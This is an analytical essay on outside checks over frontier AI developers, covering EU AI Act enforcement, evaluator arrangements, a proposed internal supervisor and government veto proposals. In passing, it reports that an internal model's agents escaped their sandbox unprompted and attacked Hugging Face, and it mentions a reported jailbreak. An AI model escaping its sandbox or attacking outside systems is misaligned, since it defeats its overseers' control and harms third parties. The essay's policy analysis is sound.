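An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. That would have rewarded developers for submitting to checks, but they would also have looked for the most lenient certifier, since its approval would protect them in court as well as in public.

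### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving an outside body a real veto. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is one large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at large. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Public money funds this work, and the company can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator.

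Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A company that expected to earn more than that from the model might still decide to pay. It could also challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

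Under the Act, a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Officials therefore have to build a case while customers use the model, as American car regulators do before a recall.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission may therefore have had no authority over the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. It also has no authority over sales outside Europe, so criminals could use an American version of a restricted model to attack a European hospital. Companies might respond to a restriction by changing the model everywhere, to avoid maintaining two versions, or by not offering it in Europe.

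### The outside bodies compared

| Outside body | Who pays and picks it | What it sees | When it acts | What it can stop | Who can enforce or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic picks it; METR takes no fee | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, with three exclusions | While the company works, then in published reports | Nothing | Anthropic could end the voluntary access |
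| Apollo and three others at OpenAI | OpenAI picks them | What OpenAI thinks each task needs | During training and internal use; four months for Apollo | Nothing | OpenAI could decline to renew |
| Auditor under the accord | The company picks it | Whether the controls work as intended | When the company arranges it | Nothing | No court can enforce the promise |
| Board committee under the accord | The company's board | Reports from internal and outside checkers | When the board lets it | Whatever the board lets it stop | Whoever elects the directors |
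| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | The company, unless the state assigns auditors | The records that the audit covers | Yearly from 2028 | Nothing by itself | The state can enforce the duty |
| Auditor on California's registry | The client chooses from the registry | The records that the audit covers | When a client commissions an audit | Nothing by itself | The registry can drop an auditor |
| European Commission | Public money; officials pick the experts | Documents, the model and its source code | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Sales in the EU, on pain of a fine | The Commission enforces; EU courts can overrule it |

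The organizations that see a model earliest have no power to stop it, and the Commission, which has that power, mostly acts later. A company's agreement with METR or Apollo could allow the evaluator to alert a regulator before a release, but the alert would be useful only if the regulator could act within days.

### A supervisor with a short list of stops

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator who can inspect and publish but cannot stop anything is an auditor, and that "an audit arrives after the training run". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision depends on three things missing from Anthropic's plan. First, a bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding pay. Second, the supervisor can escalate in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, if the bank ignores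 it. Third, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. The reply is slightly unfair to METR, which takes no fee and can object during a training run, though METR cannot give Anthropic an order.

One proposal is to place a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. An independent body that does not yet exist would run the fund. If five companies contributed equally, one that left in anger would take a fifth of the money with it, whereas an evaluator with only one client can lose all its funding when that client leaves.

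A worried supervisor would first go to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. That person could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

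A short list makes abuse less likely and lets managers know in advance what they need permission for. But it may not cover how the Hugging Face attack began. The agents got out of their sandbox by themselves, without anyone at OpenAI proposing it, and staff then decided that the evaluation could continue. The list would need a fourth item, covering the decision to continue or resume a run after agents have escaped.

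The supervisor's authority would initially come from a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they think durable oversight will eventually require a law. They also suggest that the supervisor's power to stop developers should begin only after a set number of them have signed. A committee that expects rivals to release the same model may stop refusing, and a stop that bound most developers would weaken that reason for giving in. However, companies could delay the whole arrangement by not signing.

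### What happened at Credit Suisse

Bank supervision also began with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, members of the New York clearing house agreed to let it examine them when rumours spread. The clearing house published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed an examination. Legislation later replaced this arrangement.

A supervisor can have access, independence and legal power and still fail to prevent a collapse, as happened at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA, the Swiss regulator, inspected the bank 108 times and identified 382 points on which it had to act. FINMA also brought enforcement proceedings and demanded changes to how the bank managed risk. Customers lost confidence anyway, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised FINMA for relaxing a capital requirement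 for Credit Suisse in 2017.

FINMA had information and time, but it lacked some tools, including the power to fine a bank. It never used its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence, understandably, because doing that to such a large bank could have started the panic everyone feared. Delaying a training run has no comparable side effect, as OpenAI's pauses showed, so a supervisor of AI developers might be more willing to use its strongest power.

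In other ways the AI supervisor's job would be harder. Bank supervisors can measure capital and cash using rules that most countries share, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. A government can also repay depositors after a bank fails, but it could not undo a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

### Amodei's call for a government veto

In his 30 November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let authorities block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. He had a commercial reason as well as a moral one, because Anthropic's own restraint does not bind its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

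Under the limits he proposed, according to Mynavi News, government agencies or testers they had approved would examine the models. Officials could block a model only through a clear procedure, and only if it posed a risk that society could not accept. They could also act if a model reached a set level of capability without the matching safety and security measures. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. A company that followed the rules would remain liable for damage caused by its own carelessness. Without that liability, a government's approval would shield managers from blame, as committees did in the blame experiments.

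In June he proposed narrower grounds for using the power. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), he wanted it to cover only four kinds of risk, with guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists national security among the main concerns that the tests he now wants would address. Officials could apply that category much more broadly than they could a failed test for biological weapons.

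A US government order issued two days after the June essay showed why procedure matters. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* reports that Anthropic cut off foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June after a directive from the Trump administration, which had given the industry no warning. thezvi, in *AI #173*, says the order arrived at 5.23 on a Friday afternoon. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration, Fable was asked to fix some code and found weaknesses that older models could also find. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable returned. thezvi considers this impossible, because a model has to be able to find flaws in code to repair them.

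Officials could answer that they had a report of a dangerous weakness and stopped access while they investigated, which is the default the engineers wanted before the Challenger launch. But if officials stop access by default, the company needs a test it can pass and someone it can appeal to. If thezvi's account is right, Anthropic could meet the condition only by making the model worse at programming.

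### Whether a veto would protect incumbents

Freedom Bunker also reports objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He argues that Amodei has thought at length about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could switch it off. He adds that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep others out.

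The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework partly address this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt, but a company just over the thresholds would have to pay for audits and reports from a much smaller income than Anthropic's. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about fixed costs. They suggest shared services for smaller developers and say that the companies under scrutiny must not write the rules. Anthropic's framework is only a proposal, but a legislature that copied its thresholds would come close to letting Anthropic write the rules.

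A veto over new models can also protect companies that already have a good one on sale. If an agency blocks a challenger's model for six months, the leader's existing product faces less competition, even if the agency treats all companies alike. The agency could reduce this advantage by reviewing released models to the same standard and withdrawing those that fail.

### Governments that want speed

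A government may also want AI development to move quickly. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* reports that Trump has broadly opposed tighter regulation because he thinks it could slow economic growth and weaken the United States against China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An order Trump issued in early June is consistent with this. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*, it gave the government voluntary access to models without requiring developers to seek approval.

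Governments also buy these systems and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, sometimes depend on the companies for investment income and taxes. An agency with such motives may accept more risk than the developer does. Under Amodei's proposal, this alone would not lead to the release of more dangerous models, because the agency would approve whatever the company wanted to release and the company could still hold models back. The proposal would become dangerous if officials could also order a release, or if managers relied on the agency and became less careful.

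Although the administration wants speed, its June directive stopped two of the most capable models in the world. Its threshold for stopping a model seems to vary from case to case, which makes it hard for managers to predict a veto and prepare for it. Published tests and written reasons would help them, and would also expose an official who approved a model for political reasons.

### When publication is enough

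An outsider without a veto can still change a decision by making the risky choice less attractive to those who decide. In the worked example, management gains 2 from a release and expects to lose 1 from a 5 per cent risk of disaster (0.05 × 20), for an expected net gain of 1. It would hold the model back if it expected to lose more than 1, half its gain from the release, from a critical report. If the evaluator had only a 60 per cent chance of noticing the danger, the loss from a report would have to be about 1.7.

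The best evidence concerns the effect of public embarrassment on developers. In the week when Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR then publicly set out the terms it thought developers should accept. A day later, Anthropic announced that it would not veto METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open, so it may have conceded the point before the story appeared, but public attention made the concession harder to reverse.

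Disclosure by one company can also lead another to check for problems of its own. Anthropic searched its records for breaches only after OpenAI had admitted to the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He has a stake in this account and names no practice or company, but the effect is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a few specialists.

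Customers could have the same influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect hospitals and banks to prefer a developer that can show who checked its model, because they have to defend their own decisions. This is still a prediction, and they concede that it will happen only if buyers ask. Customers also care most about faults that affect them, so a hospital has good reason to reject a model that misreads scans but much less reason to worry that the developer uses the same model carelessly in its own research.

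Insurers have more reason to care about rare disasters, because they would have to pay for them. An insurer could read METR's reports and charge a developer with poor controls more, or refuse to cover it. However, an insurer that has capped its liability at $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its premium would reflect the chance of a disaster but not the full cost.

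Outsiders' findings can have an effect when someone with power is listening. Amazon had no veto over Fable, but its jailbreak report helped get the model restricted within days. Similarly, honest auditors in Gujarat changed the behaviour of plants where the regulator was likely to act. The quick restriction doesn't mean Amazon's report was sound, though, and a company that sells competing products may have mixed motives for reporting a rival.

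Courts work more slowly, but a published warning can serve as evidence for years. If an evaluator tells a developer in writing that a safeguard does not work, and the developer releases the model anyway, an injured person can use the warning to show that the company knew. Amodei's proposal would preserve this pressure by keeping companies liable even when they comply with the rules. Liability also gives a company's lawyers a reason to want fewer findings on paper, so the evaluator's right to publish needs to be in the contract before the evaluator finds anything.
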